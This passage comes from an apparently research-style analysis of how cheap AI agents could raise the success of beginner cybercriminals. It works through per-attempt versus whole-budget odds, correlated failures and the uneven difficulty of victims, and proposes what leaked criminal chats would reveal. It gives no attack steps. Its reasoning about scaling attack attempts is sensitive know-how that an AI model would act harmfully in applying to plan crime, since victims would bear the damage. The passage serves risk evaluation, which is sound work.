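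The price per attempt can also reverse the comparison with bought services. Suppose the beginner has $5,000, access costs $1,000 per victim, and an agent costs $50 per attempt, about what GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost. The beginner can make five attempts through a broker, with a 12% chance of at least one success, or 100 attempts with the agent, with a 95% chance. AI adds almost nothing per attempt to what money could buy, but it makes a large difference over the whole budget. An evaluator should report both the per-attempt and whole-budget results, and let participants in all three groups make as many attempts as their time and allowance permit.

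Some criminals have had far more opportunities than they could use. According to Sanabria, the men who broke into Uber had more than 100,000 working logins, ranked the companies by popularity, and used only one set besides Uber's before police arrested them. They were limited by time, and an AI agent would have let them use more of the logins in the time they had.

Murray and colleagues also separate these effects, calling a better chance of success per attack "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift". In their results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor to increased harm. The reasons given were that more attempts attract the police and require more infrastructure. Those are good reasons, but most of the estimates came from language models playing experts, and the work predates the cheap agents of late 2026.

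The 95% figure also depends heavily on attempts being independent. Suppose that 90% of beginners have an agent that a common defence always stops, while the other 10% succeed in 28.8% of attempts. The average chance per attempt is still 0.0288, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of beginners have succeeded even once, because the same defence stops the rest every time. The average number of successful attacks is still 2.88 per beginner, so victims are no better off overall, but far fewer beginners carry out those attacks, and each does more damage.

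Researchers have found a similar pattern when language models make repeated attempts at the same problem. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks very quickly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over many problems can improve much more slowly, because a few very hard problems hold it back. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result from the spread of difficulty:

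*average chance of at least one success = 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ*

Here *p* differs from problem to problem. Unequal difficulty does less to slow an attacker who moves to a new, unrelated victim each time, since a hard victim uses up only one attempt. It slows the attacker a great deal if the difficulty recurs with every victim because of a weakness in their agent or their own judgement. Getting arrested or losing an AI account also ends the whole series of attempts at once. An evaluator can measure where the difficulty comes from by having each participant attack several practice networks and checking whether failures cluster by person, network or agent.

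### What a future leak should show

A leak from 2027 or later could provide evidence unavailable from any trial, because it would show real criminals at work. If AI is removing skill barriers, four changes should appear in the chats, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Sign | Rival explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer specialists | The group buys their work from outsiders, or has dropped part of its business | Payments to suppliers, and the range of work the group still does |
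| Less mentoring | Recruits arrive already trained, or learn in an office or on calls | Recruits' earlier aliases and jobs |
| Fewer requests for help | People ask in a channel that didn't leak, or write less for fear of leaks | Whether other kinds of message fell too |
| Successful newcomers | They are veterans with new names, bought their access, or got lucky | Their past payments, and how many newcomers failed |

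Researchers should count requests for help per newcomer, since a group that recruits fewer people will also send fewer requests. They should also record what newcomers ask about. If newcomers stop asking what error messages mean but still ask which victim to pursue, AI has probably taken over explaining errors but not choosing victims.

Successful newcomers would be the most persuasive sign that AI removes the skill barrier, but only if the failures are also visible. At the beginner's unaided success rate of 0.72%, 1,000 newcomers making one attempt each would produce about seven successes without AI. Panel data like LockBit's, which include accounts that earned nothing, would therefore be more useful than another set of chats between people who succeeded.

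The timing of a change would also help identify its cause. If AI is responsible, requests for help should fall soon after members start using a better model, and fall most for the work that the model does well. A new recruitment policy or a move to a private channel would be more likely to affect every kind of question at once. Members' saved conversations with an AI system would be even better evidence, since they would show whether members had stopped asking these questions or were asking the AI instead.

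The strongest evidence would come from a group that suddenly lost access to AI, perhaps because the provider closed its accounts. If newcomers then stopped succeeding while experienced members only slowed down, AI had been supplying a skill that the newcomers lacked. If everyone slowed down by about the same amount, AI had mostly been saving them time. Researchers would have to check that the group didn't switch to another model within a few days, since switching is now easy.
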